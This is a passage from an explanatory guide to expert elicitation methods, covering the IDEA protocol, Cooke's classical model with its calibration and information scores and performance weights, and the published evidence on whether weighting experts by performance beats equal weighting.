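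Cooke's figures also suggest that a panel should give ranges instead of single numbers. In 49 panels from an earlier comparison, the plain average of the experts' middle estimates was off by an average of 1,472 times the true value, because a few errors were enormous. When the analysts combined the experts' full distributions with equal weights and took the median of the combined distribution, the average error was 3.8 times the true value. Part of this improvement comes from using a median, which Delphi already does, but an organiser can combine distributions only if the experts have given ranges.

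### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's two private answers and adds a discussion between them. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend about 10 to 20 participants with varied backgrounds. In the first step, "investigate", participants research the questions and give private estimates. They may consult anyone except each other. The organiser then sends them a graph of all the estimates, labelled with code names.

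In the "discuss" step, a facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. The participants share their evidence and try to settle what the question means, but they don't try to agree on an answer. In the "estimate" step they answer again in private, and in the "aggregate" step the organiser combines these second answers, usually by taking a plain average.

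When the target question is a quantity, participants answer it in four steps:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 percent, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The order matters because people who start with a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it. Starting with the extremes makes them think about how each could come about. Confidence below 50 percent would mean that the participant expects the truth to lie outside their range, which is rarely what they believe.

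Since participants choose their own confidence levels, the organiser has to convert their ranges to a common level, usually 80 or 90 percent. If *L* is the lowest value, *U* the highest, *B* the best guess, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the common level, the new limits are *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C* and *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*. For example, if a volcanologist expects an avalanche to travel between 2 and 6 kilometres, with a best guess of 3.5 and 60 percent confidence, the 80 percent range is 1.5 to 6.8 kilometres. This method is crude, but participants can correct the result in the second round if it doesn't match their beliefs. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less overconfident when they had to state their own confidence first, which is a reason not to simply ask everyone for an 80 percent range.

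When participants estimate the probability of a single event, they give only a lowest, highest and best estimate, because people tend to get confused when asked how confident they are in a probability. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) note in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that it is unclear what the lowest and highest estimates mean when the event can happen only once. Many researchers justify asking for them as a way to improve the best estimate, but Hanea and colleagues want more evidence that it does.

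### How well IDEA has worked

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the whole procedure by email, asking participants to predict future events at the Great Barrier Reef. Seventy-six people, randomly divided into eight groups, completed the first round, and 58 of them completed the second. The researchers later scored the answers to 13 of the questions against monitoring data.

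One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count per two-minute survey of a particular reef. In one group, everyone except a participant code-named LouLou said 0.5 or fewer, but LouLou's answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, LouLou and two others revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Comments from the study show how participants found such errors. One participant had written 60, realised during the discussion that this was a mistake, and changed it to 0.6. Another mentioned that the previous year's count had been only 0.05, which a median and quartiles would not have conveyed. The example slightly overstates the benefit of IDEA's discussion, because the group's median was already 0.5 or less in the first round, so a Delphi panel would have avoided the worst of the error without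 any discussion.

The overall improvement was smaller. The groups' 80 percent ranges typically contained the truth on 9 of the 13 questions in the first round and on 10 in the second, close to the ideal. Six groups became more accurate and two became less accurate. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 improved their accuracy score. But when a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only 52 percent of the time. The typical group's error score still fell from 0.031 to 0.027 (the worst possible score is about 0.3), probably because corrections of large mistakes outweighed small changes in the wrong direction.

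No control group answered twice without discussion, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of discussion from that of second thoughts. Dalkey's experiments suggest that second thoughts alone achieve little, but his students had only their background knowledge, while IDEA participants can consult outside sources. Other evidence is encouraging, though much of it comes from people who helped develop the protocol. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA groups have accurately predicted which research findings would replicate.

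The reef study provides firmer evidence on whom to recruit. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants recommended men as experts more than twice as often as women, yet the women's 80 percent ranges typically contained the truth 81 percent of the time and the men's only 61 percent. Groups of five to nine people did as well as all 58 together, as expected if their errors were correlated. Since about a quarter of participants dropped out between rounds, Hemming and colleagues advise starting with 10 to 12 per group.

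### When to choose IDEA over Delphi

No large trial has settled which method is more accurate, so the choice depends mostly on what the experts could learn from each other. IDEA is better if they have different evidence or might interpret the question differently, as is common when a panel spans several disciplines. IDEA also asks for ranges by default, though an organiser can add them to a Delphi questionnaire, as the European Food Safety Authority does. Its version of Delphi also replaces the search for consensus with a fixed number of rounds and a mathematical average.

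Delphi makes more sense when the panel is too large for a useful discussion, when the questions are simple, or when no skilled facilitator is available. It also protects people who would be afraid to contradict a superior. IDEA keeps the estimates anonymous, but in a workshop everyone can see who is arguing for what. Holding the discussion in writing can solve this. RAND's ExpertLens system uses anonymous online message boards, and in the reef study the organisers collected comments by email and sent them round each day.

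Soares and colleagues, writing for health agencies, consider either method suitable when a decision needs the support of many experts. They advise against seeking consensus when officials are deciding whether to pay for more research, because a panel under pressure to agree can understate the remaining uncertainty.

Neither method takes long once the questions are ready. Hemming and colleagues allow two to six weeks to run an IDEA panel with up to 30 questions, but between two weeks and four months to prepare it. Much of the preparation time goes into wording the questions. Even so, the first answers showed that two of the 14 reef questions were ambiguous. The organisers could clarify them during the discussion, before the experts gave their final estimates.

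## Scoring and weighting the experts: Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA panels usually count every member equally. Cooke's classical model weights each expert by how well they answer the seed questions, whose true answers the organiser can check. Easier ways of picking the best experts have not worked well. In research that Colson and Cooke review, experts' rankings of one another reflected experience and publication records but not performance, and weights based on scientific citations could produce a badly calibrated panel.

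### The procedure in order

Colson and Cooke describe a study that estimated the cost of invasive species that ships had brought to the Great Lakes. For some of the target questions, experts had to estimate what the fish catch would have been if the species had never arrived, which nobody can observe.

The organiser starts by recruiting the panel. *How to conduct a classical model study* (Colson, 2016) recommends five to ten experts, although four can be enough, and more than ten add little. The Great Lakes study had nine, including academics, consultants and government scientists. The organiser then writes the target and seed questions (41 and 13 in the Great Lakes study) and tests them on a specialist outside the panel.

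Training can take from half an hour to several days. The experts learn how the scoring works and why overconfidence is dangerous, and they often practise on a few questions. They then give 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles for every question and explain their reasoning. Cooke originally recommended interviewing each expert separately and face to face, but Aspinall has often used workshops, and other organisers have used video calls. If the answers to the seed questions already exist somewhere, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) recommends that a facilitator be present while remote experts answer them.

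The organiser next scores the experts on the seed questions, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the experts' distributions for each target question. Before reporting the result, the organiser checks how much it would change if any one expert were left out and shows the experts the combined answers. The report names the experts but does not reveal who gave which answer. In the Great Lakes study, the combined median estimate of the yearly loss to sport fishing was $106 million, with a 5 percent chance that the loss was above $800 million.

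### What makes a good seed question

Since the seed questions stand in for the target questions, the two should be as similar as possible. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by their subject and by whether the answer exists yet:

| | Answer not yet available | Answer already exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same subject as the target questions | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Neighbouring subject | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

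For example, suppose a panel meets in November 2019 to forecast the share of children in Europe who will be unvaccinated in 2030. If the only official report on the shares for 2015 to 2018 is due that December, the panel could estimate those too. Nobody could look up the answers, and the experts might not notice that these were test questions. The Great Lakes study did something similar by asking about fish landings and fishing trips in 2006 before government agencies had published the figures.

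Organisers who can't wait for new data can use unpublished reports or unusual subsets of published data. In a study of breastfeeding and intelligence, the experts were told that breastfeeding in an American survey had ended at an average age of 9.12 weeks, and were asked to estimate the average for the 1,583 breastfed children who had no siblings. When there are no data on the subject, the seed questions can be about closely related subjects. For a parasite that had appeared in a new species of oyster, they were about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

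General knowledge questions make poor seed questions. Colson and Cooke cite a 1988 study in which experts did no better than other people on almanac questions, and their scores on those questions did not predict how well they would do in their own field. Hanea and Nane add that seed questions should have the same format as the target questions and, like them, make experts weigh several uncertainties together. If the panel covers several disciplines, each discipline needs its share of the seed questions or a separate panel.

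Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, and most panels since 2006 have used about ten. Hanea and Nane now advise at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions, based on experience rather than research. Cooke (2022) accepts in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but considers them a reasonable compromise because such differences are common. Critics want far more questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke and his critics can both be right, because ten questions are enough to expose a very overconfident expert but too few to rank two good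 ones.

### The calibration score

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth has probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) of falling in these bins, from lowest to highest. After *N* seed questions, the organiser counts the fraction *s* of the truths that fell in each bin and calculates

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

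Here ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means the sum over the four bins. An empty bin contributes zero. *T* is zero if the fractions match the probabilities exactly, and grows as they differ more.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will have some mismatch by chance. The calibration score, *C*, is the probability that such an expert would have a *T* at least as large as the one observed. It is the p-value of a standard statistical test, and the organiser reads it from the chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (the four fractions must add up to 1, so only three can vary freely). A score near 0 means the expert's ranges are almost certainly unreliable.

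Suppose experts A and B each answer ten seed questions. The true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across A's bins, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 across B's. For A, each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069 and each middle bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The total is 0.044, and multiplying by 2*N* = 20 gives *T* = 0.89 and a calibration score of 0.83. For B, *T* is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. A's score is the highest possible on ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a true answer in each outer bin. A score of 1 requires at least 20 questions.

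The chi-squared distribution is only a rough approximation when there are ten questions. It also requires the seed questions to be independent. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) considers this assumption often implausible.

### The information score and the weight

The second score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. For each question, the organiser finds the lowest and highest values that any expert gave, includes the true answer if it is known, and extends this interval by 10 percent at each end. The information score for the question is

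*I* = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

where *r* is the fraction of the interval that each of the expert's bins covers. The score is zero if the expert's distribution is no more concentrated than a flat one. An expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions.

For a percentage, the organiser can use the interval from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 divides that interval into bins covering 30, 20, 20 and 30 percent of it, and scores 0.55. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, so halving the width of the range here roughly doubles the score. But Hanea and Nane point out that someone with a much wider range, who answers 15, 17 and 75, scores almost the same as the second expert, because this answer puts 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17.

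The expert's weight is proportional to

*w* = *C* × *I* if *C* is at least *α*, and 0 otherwise

where *α* is the cut-off, the lowest calibration score that still counts. The organiser divides each *w* by the panel's total so that the weights add up to 1. The table continues the example without a cut-off and assumes that B is twice as informative as A:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
| --- | --- | --- |
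| Truths in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| *T* | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.0036 |
| Weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |

B would have to be about 460 times as informative to match A's weight. According to Cooke, information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three.

With a cut-off of 0.05, B would get no weight. Cooke describes three ways to choose the cut-off. The organiser can fix it at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that everyone gets some weight. The third way is to try different cut-offs, score each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off whose combination has the highest product of calibration and information. This "optimised" version often gives weight to only one or two experts.

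### Why the weights are so unequal

The method is meant to favour A this strongly. B's ranges missed the truth on six questions out of ten, so plans based on them would often fail, even though narrower ranges look more useful to an official. Cooke wants precision to matter only when experts are about equally well calibrated. Multiplying the scores has this effect because calibration scores in a panel often differ by several orders of magnitude.

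In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, a gap very unlikely to be due to luck. By comparison, if one expert has one true value in each outer bin on a ten-question test and another has four in each, the first expert's score is about 160,000 times the second's.

Fairness is another argument for scoring experts this way. Aspinall (2013) lists as a principle that nobody should judge the experts' competence before processing their answers. All the experts take the same test, and they and the organiser commit to the scoring method before they know whom it will favour.

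Many users are still uncomfortable with the result. Colson has heard complaints such as "Why am I paying for this expert and then giving her zero weight?" In the Great Lakes study, calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and seven of the nine experts got no weight. In 13 to 15 of the 33 studies, depending on the version of the weights, one expert got all the weight. An official may find it hard to defend a decision based on one person's numbers, particularly to the experts whose numbers did not count.

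Defenders of the method reply that experts with zero weight still contribute. When a single expert gets all the weight, according to Colson and Cooke, it is usually because adding anyone else would dilute the best answers, not because the others did badly. Every expert also helps determine the interval over which the organiser spreads the distributions. In a study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, only two experts had any weight, but removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, would have cut the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

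The weights also depend on luck, which is a more serious problem than hurt feelings. If two of the truths that fell outside B's ranges had landed in the middle bins instead, one from each side, B's calibration score would have been 0.10 and B's weight about 20 percent. With many seed questions, even a perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to get any calibration score between 0 and 1, and so has a 1 in 20 chance of falling below a cut-off of 0.05. If two such experts are equally informative and their scores are independent, one will get more than twice the other's weight half the time.

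Hanea and Nane give an example in which an expert gets less weight because some estimates are exactly right. Two experts gave the same 90 percent ranges on ten questions, but the first expert's middle estimate was exactly correct on four of them. The method counts a true value equal to the middle estimate as falling in the bin below it, so the first expert had 1, 6, 2 and 1 true values in the four bins, from lowest to highest. This gave the first expert a calibration score of 0.39, while the other expert got the maximum of 0.83.

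Hanea and Nane consider both experts well calibrated and advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05. That advice is sensible, but the formula would still give the second expert about twice the weight of the first. The scores are therefore more trustworthy for deciding which experts to leave out than for dividing the weight among the rest. Whether weighted panels are more accurate than unweighted ones has to be tested against data.

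### How the score rewards honesty

Experts who know they will be scored may be tempted to adjust their answers. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70 percent, and their score will be the probability they gave to whatever happens. By their own estimate, reporting 70 percent would score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting 100 percent would score 0.7. A "strictly proper" scoring rule removes this temptation, because experts can maximise their expected score only by reporting what they believe.

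*Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) proves that the product of the two scores has this property in the long run if there is a cut-off. The proof assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent. Experts can raise their information score by narrowing their ranges, but with enough seed questions the extra misses push their calibration score below the cut-off.

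Suppose an expert is 70 percent confident in each range but reports it as a 90 percent range. If the expert's beliefs are accurate, about 6 of 20 true values will fall outside the ranges, giving a calibration score of about 0.10. With 100 questions and 30 misses, the score would be about one in a million. With the usual ten or so questions, the score penalizes this exaggeration much less reliably.

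The reward also applies only to the seed questions. An expert with a stake in the decision could recognise them, answer them honestly, and then slant the answers to the target questions. Mixing the two sets of questions makes this harder, especially if the answers to the seed questions don't exist yet.

The method scores all the seed questions together because a rule that scores each one separately can reward honesty but still fail to identify good experts. In Cooke's example, an expert gives a 50 percent chance of heads for each of 100 coin tosses. Scoring each toss separately gives the expert the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would show that the expert was badly wrong about the coin.

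A computer could also search directly for the weights that give the combined panel the best score. Cooke rejects this because, on real data, the resulting weights generally don't reflect how well the individual experts did. Searching this way would also encourage experts to tilt their answers towards the outcome they want.

### Global and item weights

Global weights use each expert's average information score, so an expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights use the expert's information score for each question, so their weight rises where their range is narrow and falls where it is wide. The calibration score is the same on every question.

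Suppose two volcanologists are equally well calibrated, but one specialises in lava domes and the other in avalanches. The dome specialist's information score is 2 on a question about the dome and 1 on a question about an avalanche, and the avalanche specialist's scores are the reverse. If their average information scores are equal, global weights give each of them half the weight on both questions. Item weights give two thirds of the weight on each question to the specialist in its subject.

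Item weights are attractive because experts can signal that they know little about a question by widening their range. But item weights help only if experts can judge how much they know, and Cooke mentions anecdotal evidence that they work better when experts have had more training. Colson and Cooke report that organisers use item weights more often than global weights. In 14 of the 33 studies, item weights gave the panel a higher combined score on the seed questions than global weights did. In many of the others, the two kinds of weights gave identical results, which always happens when one expert has all the weight.

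### Averaging distributions or averaging quantiles

Once the weights are set, the organiser still has to decide what to average. Suppose that two experts with equal weights estimate the percentage of households that will obey an evacuation order, and disagree:

| | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Expert 2 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Average of the quantiles | 22.5 | 32.5 | 42.5 |
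| Average of the distributions | 6 | 35 | 59 |

Averaging quantiles means averaging each column. The classical model instead averages distributions. The organiser takes a possible value and averages the experts' probabilities that the true value is below it. For example, expert 1 gives a 95 percent chance that fewer than 25 percent of households will obey, and expert 2 gives about 3 percent, so the average is 49 percent. Repeating this for every value gives the combined distribution.

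Averaging the experts' quantiles implies a 90 percent chance that between 22.5 and 42.5 percent of households will obey. But expert 1 gives that range only a 12 percent chance, and expert 2 gives it 13 percent, so an official would see a confident forecast that neither expert believes. Averaging their distributions instead gives a range of 6 to 59 percent, from which the official can see that the experts disagree.

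Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains the difference mathematically. If two experts' distributions have means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and variances *σ*₁² and *σ*₂², the average of the distributions has variance

(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)/2 + (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)²/4

The second term grows as the experts' estimates move further apart. Averaging quantiles leaves it out, and the resulting variance is never larger than the first term. If expert 2 had answered 70, 80 and 90, the averaged quantiles would still have spanned 20 points.

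Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging distributions and always gives a sharper forecast. They argue that this sharper forecast can be better even when the average of the distributions is overconfident. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, also note that averaging distributions can spread the forecast too widely. This can happen when every expert is well calibrated, because averaging distributions adds the experts' disagreement to their individual uncertainty.

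Most experts in Cooke's panels are overconfident, however, so the extra width corrects for their overconfidence. Cooke compared the methods on 49 studies, weighting the experts equally. A standard test at the 5 percent level rejected the averaged quantiles as badly calibrated in 28 studies, but rejected the averaged distributions in only two. Averaging quantiles also means averaging the experts' middle estimates, which produced the enormous errors in the previous section's comparison. A larger panel might not help. Cooke (2026) uses simulated data in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* to show that when extreme errors are common enough, an average may never stabilize, however many estimates go into it.

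An organiser may average quantiles without realising that the distributions could be averaged instead, because averaging quantiles takes only a few sums in a spreadsheet. It is the right method for a different task, filling in a value between two others. Suppose that experts have estimated how wide a plume of pollution will be 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, and the organiser needs an estimate for 15 kilometres. The two widths differ because the plume spreads as it travels, not because the experts disagree. Averaging the distributions would treat the difference as disagreement, and could make the width at 15 kilometres look more uncertain than the width at 20.

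## Testing whether performance weights are worth the trouble

Performance weights take more work than equal weights, because somebody has to find seed questions and the experts have to answer them. The extra work makes sense only if performance weights give better answers than equal weights do. The best evidence would come from the target questions, but their true answers rarely become known, so researchers mostly test the weights on the seed questions.

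### Why the first results looked so good

The simplest test scores the weighted and the equally weighted combinations on the seed questions. Researchers usually compare their combined scores (calibration times information).

Performance weights nearly always beat equal weights on this test. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues report in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that they did so in 76 of 78 studies, 45 of which Cooke and Goossens published in 2008. In the 33 more recent studies, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights typically multiplied the combined score by 3.4.

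But the test uses the same questions to choose the experts and to judge the choice, so experts who were lucky on those questions are more likely to be chosen, and the same luck then makes the choice look better than it is. Suppose nine experts are all perfectly calibrated and their scores are independent. With many seed questions, each calibration score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the highest of the nine will average 0.9. An organiser who gives that expert all the weight will report a score of about 0.9, but on new questions the same expert will average 0.5, like the other eight.

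### Holding some questions back

Cross-validation gets around this problem by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. With ten seed questions, it works like this:

1. Hold back two questions, score the experts on the other eight, and calculate their weights.
2. Combine the experts' distributions for the two held-back questions, once with these weights and once with equal weights.
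3. Score both combinations on the two questions.
4. Repeat this for all 45 possible pairs and average the scores.

Performance weights are judged better in a study if their average combined score is higher. Holding back more questions would make each test more informative, but would leave so few for setting the weights that the weights would be unstable. Colson and Cooke recommend using 80 percent of the questions to set the weights, partly because the weights then resemble those the real study used.

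The first such test was less encouraging than the original results. In 2008 Robert Clemen held back one question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in nine. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least this well 21 percent of the time. Lin and Cheng then applied the same test to larger sets of studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 but no significant difference in a set of 40.

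Cooke objects that testing performance weights by holding back one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert puts the chance of heads at 80 percent, another puts it at 20 percent, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the weights depend on how probable each expert thought these results were, the two experts get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50 percent. If one of the tails is held back, the other nine tosses include five heads and four tails, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32 percent chance. A head that is held back also gets only a 32 percent chance. Over all ten tosses, the weighted forecasts give the actual results about a hundredth of the probability that equal weights give them.

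Bias in the test causes part of this loss, but part is a fair penalty for relying too heavily on nine tosses. If the forecaster used the same lopsided weights on ten new tosses, and five came up heads, the weighted forecasts would still give the results only half the probability that equal weights do. Holding back two tosses at a time reduces the bias only somewhat, so the later tests probably also understate the benefit of performance weights.

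Those tests split the seed questions differently. Cooke took 13 panels with at least 16 seed questions each, divided the questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke held back 20 percent of the questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) applied the same test to a larger collection.

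| Test | Share of questions held back | Wins for performance weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clemen, 2008 | One question at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 20 percent | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2020 | 20 percent | 42 of 49 studies |

If the methods performed equally well, 26 or more wins in 33 studies would happen less than once in a thousand times, and 42 or more in 49 about once in five million. However, the rows are not separate pieces of evidence, because the 49 studies include the 33. The result also depends on what share of the questions is used to set the weights. When Colson and Cooke used only 30 or 40 percent, performance weights won 20 of the 33 studies, which could easily be chance. This is not very surprising, because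 weights based on three or four questions mostly reflect luck.

### Narrower ranges, slightly worse calibration

On the held-back questions in the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.54 with equal weights and 0.43 with performance weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. Performance weights made calibration somewhat worse but scored better overall because they made the distributions more concentrated. In the 33 studies, the information score for performance weights was about twice that for equal weights, roughly equivalent to ranges half as wide.

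This trade raises the combined score by a factor of 1.6, since calibration is multiplied by 0.8 and information by 2. That is close to the typical advantage of 1.63 in the 49 studies. An engineer choosing between two designs may need the narrower range to tell them apart, but an official who mainly fears surprises may prefer the wider one. Still, the fall in calibration from 0.54 to 0.43 is small compared with the usual gaps between members of the same panel.

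The advantage also varies from study to study. In a study of errors by flight crews, performance weights scored about 7.5 times as high as equal weights on the held-back questions. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, they scored less than half as high as equal weights on the held-back questions, despite scoring much higher on the questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke suggest that an organiser who sees such a reversal might choose equal weights for that study.

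The number of experts and seed questions explained little of these differences. The quality of the best expert mattered more. When the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the combined score of performance weights was typically 2.1 times that of equal weights, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies. This makes sense, because performance weights can only give more weight to good experts if the panel has some.

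Good cross-validation results support the general practice of weighting experts by performance, but they don't show that the particular weights in a study are right. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. An official who receives one expert's numbers should know that a different expert might have been chosen if three of the seed questions had been different.

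### Whether skill persists

Performance weights assume that an expert who did well on the seed questions will also do well on others. There is room to improve on the average expert. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, found that only 133 of 516 experts, about a quarter, had calibration scores above 0.05. Most panels had one or two such experts. But an expert can do well on the seed questions because of luck, or badly because of tiredness or an unfortunate choice of questions.

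To test whether luck could explain the differences, the researchers scrambled the panels. Suppose 15 experts have answered ten seed questions. A computer shuffles the 15 answers among the experts, separately for each question, so that every scrambled expert has a mixture of the panel's answers. Equal weights still give the same combination, because the panel's answers to each question have not changed. If the original experts differed only by luck, the scrambled panel's scores should look much like the real panel's.

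The researchers scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times by randomly redistributing the answers among the experts. The scrambled panels usually did not score as well as the real ones. In 20 of the 49, the experts' average calibration score was higher in the real panel than in at least 95 percent of the scrambled versions, whereas chance alone would produce two or three such panels. This is probably because a few experts make most of the misses in a real panel, leaving the others with good scores, while scrambling spreads the misses over everyone. The researchers estimate that luck may be enough to explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of panels.

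This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better at stating ranges, at least within one session. It can't show that they will be better on the target questions or a year later. The best evidence on that comes from forecasting tournaments. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, describes a four-year tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers' participants used the IDEA protocol to forecast political, economic and military events. The organisers put the best performers of one year into a single group for the next, without telling them. That group did better than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, selected about 2 percent of its more than 3,000 volunteers as "superforecasters". Colson and Cooke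 regard its success as support for weighting by performance, but its forecasters were mostly ordinary citizens predicting current events, and specialists estimating scientific quantities may be different.

*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined where each true answer fell in each expert's distribution. In the 2018 ice sheet study, differences between questions explained 55 percent of the variation in these positions, and differences between experts explained less than 2 percent. The small share for experts doesn't contradict the scrambling test, because the calculation compares only the experts' average positions. An overconfident expert whose ranges are too high half the time and too low the other half has the same average as a perfectly calibrated one. The result therefore means that few experts erred consistently in one direction,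 but they could still differ greatly in overconfidence. The large share for questions is more worrying, because it suggests that experts are often surprised by the same things and that the choice of seed questions matters a great deal.

### If you only need a single number

Some officials want one best estimate, not a range, so Cooke and colleagues also compared the size of the errors, using 570 seed questions from the 49 studies. In the table, 100 represents the typical error from averaging the experts' middle estimates.

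| How the organiser obtains the estimate | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| Average the experts' middle estimates | 100 |
| Average their distributions with equal weights and take the median | 68 |
| Average their distributions with performance weights and take the median | 61 |

Cooke and colleagues describe these results as improvements of 46 and 65 percent because averaging the middle estimates produces 1.46 and 1.65 times as much error as the other two methods. Switching to those methods therefore reduces the error by 32 and 39 percent. Most of the benefit comes from asking for ranges and averaging the distributions, which requires no seed questions. Performance weights reduce the remaining error by about 12 percent.

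For one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, because a few high answers pulled it up, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. The researchers did not test the median of the middle estimates, which is Delphi's simpler remedy, so an organiser may gain less from asking for ranges than the table suggests.

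The figures in the table are geometric averages, in which an enormous error counts for little, whereas a few such errors can decide an ordinary average. Cooke and colleagues found that the best version of performance weights depended on how much one cared about these large errors, although averaging the middle estimates came last either way. Someone who could not survive one very bad estimate should look at the largest errors as well as the typical one.

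Eggstaff and colleagues' older data look more favourable to performance weights. The median of the performance-weighted distribution was closer to the truth than the median of the equally weighted one in 74 percent of 75 million predictions. But the predictions all came from 62 studies, which the researchers split in every possible way, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million separate predictions would be.

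Performance weights help less with single-number estimates, as one might expect from Nane and Cooke's results. They found that an expert's calibration was only weakly related to the percentage error of their middle estimates, so an expert who judges their own uncertainty well may still not give the most accurate estimate.

### The case for equal weights

Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits, mainly because expertise is hard to measure reliably and validly. A reliable measure would give an expert a similar score on a different set of questions, and a valid one would capture the knowledge that the target questions require. They directed the argument at Cooke's method but thought it applied to any weights an organiser imposes on a panel.

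Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that their evaluation had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. The later scrambling test strengthens this reply by showing that the scores are at least partly reliable, but it does less to answer the point about validity. An expert may be good at estimating last year's fish catch but bad at estimating what the catch would have been without invasive species, and no seed question can rule this out. Hanea and colleagues favour further work on performance weights but share the concern that tests on the real target questions are missing.

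In the one tournament year with enough data, the researchers applied Cooke's weights within the group of top performers. The group's forecasts became slightly more accurate, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the researchers measured it on the same questions they had used to set the weights. But the organisers had already selected this group for its accuracy, so the weights had less to improve.

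Hemming and colleagues reanalysed the answers from the Great Barrier Reef study. Performance weights barely changed the typical group's calibration score, which was 0.36 with equal weights and no higher with any version of performance weights. The versions with an optimised cut-off raised the typical information score from 1.14 to about 1.6 or more. The combined score rose from 0.41 to 0.50 with global weights and to 0.60 with item weights. But in some groups, the weighted best estimates were less accurate than the median participant's. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help but may not always do so. They set and tested the weights on the same 13 questions, so even this modest gain is probably overstated.

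Much of the favourable evidence comes from people who developed or promoted the method. Cooke is an author of the 33-study and 49-study analyses, which both used Eggstaff's program. Mazzuchi worked with Eggstaff on the original test and with Cooke on the most recent one. The less favourable early results came from outsiders. Colson and Cooke say that some of those outsiders' figures do not match the standard software's, and that Eggstaff's program matches it exactly after some corrections. These mismatches may well explain part of the disagreement. The data are public, so sceptics can check the results, and Calleo's own program reproduced the experts' scores in the older collection of studies.

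### When the seed questions are related

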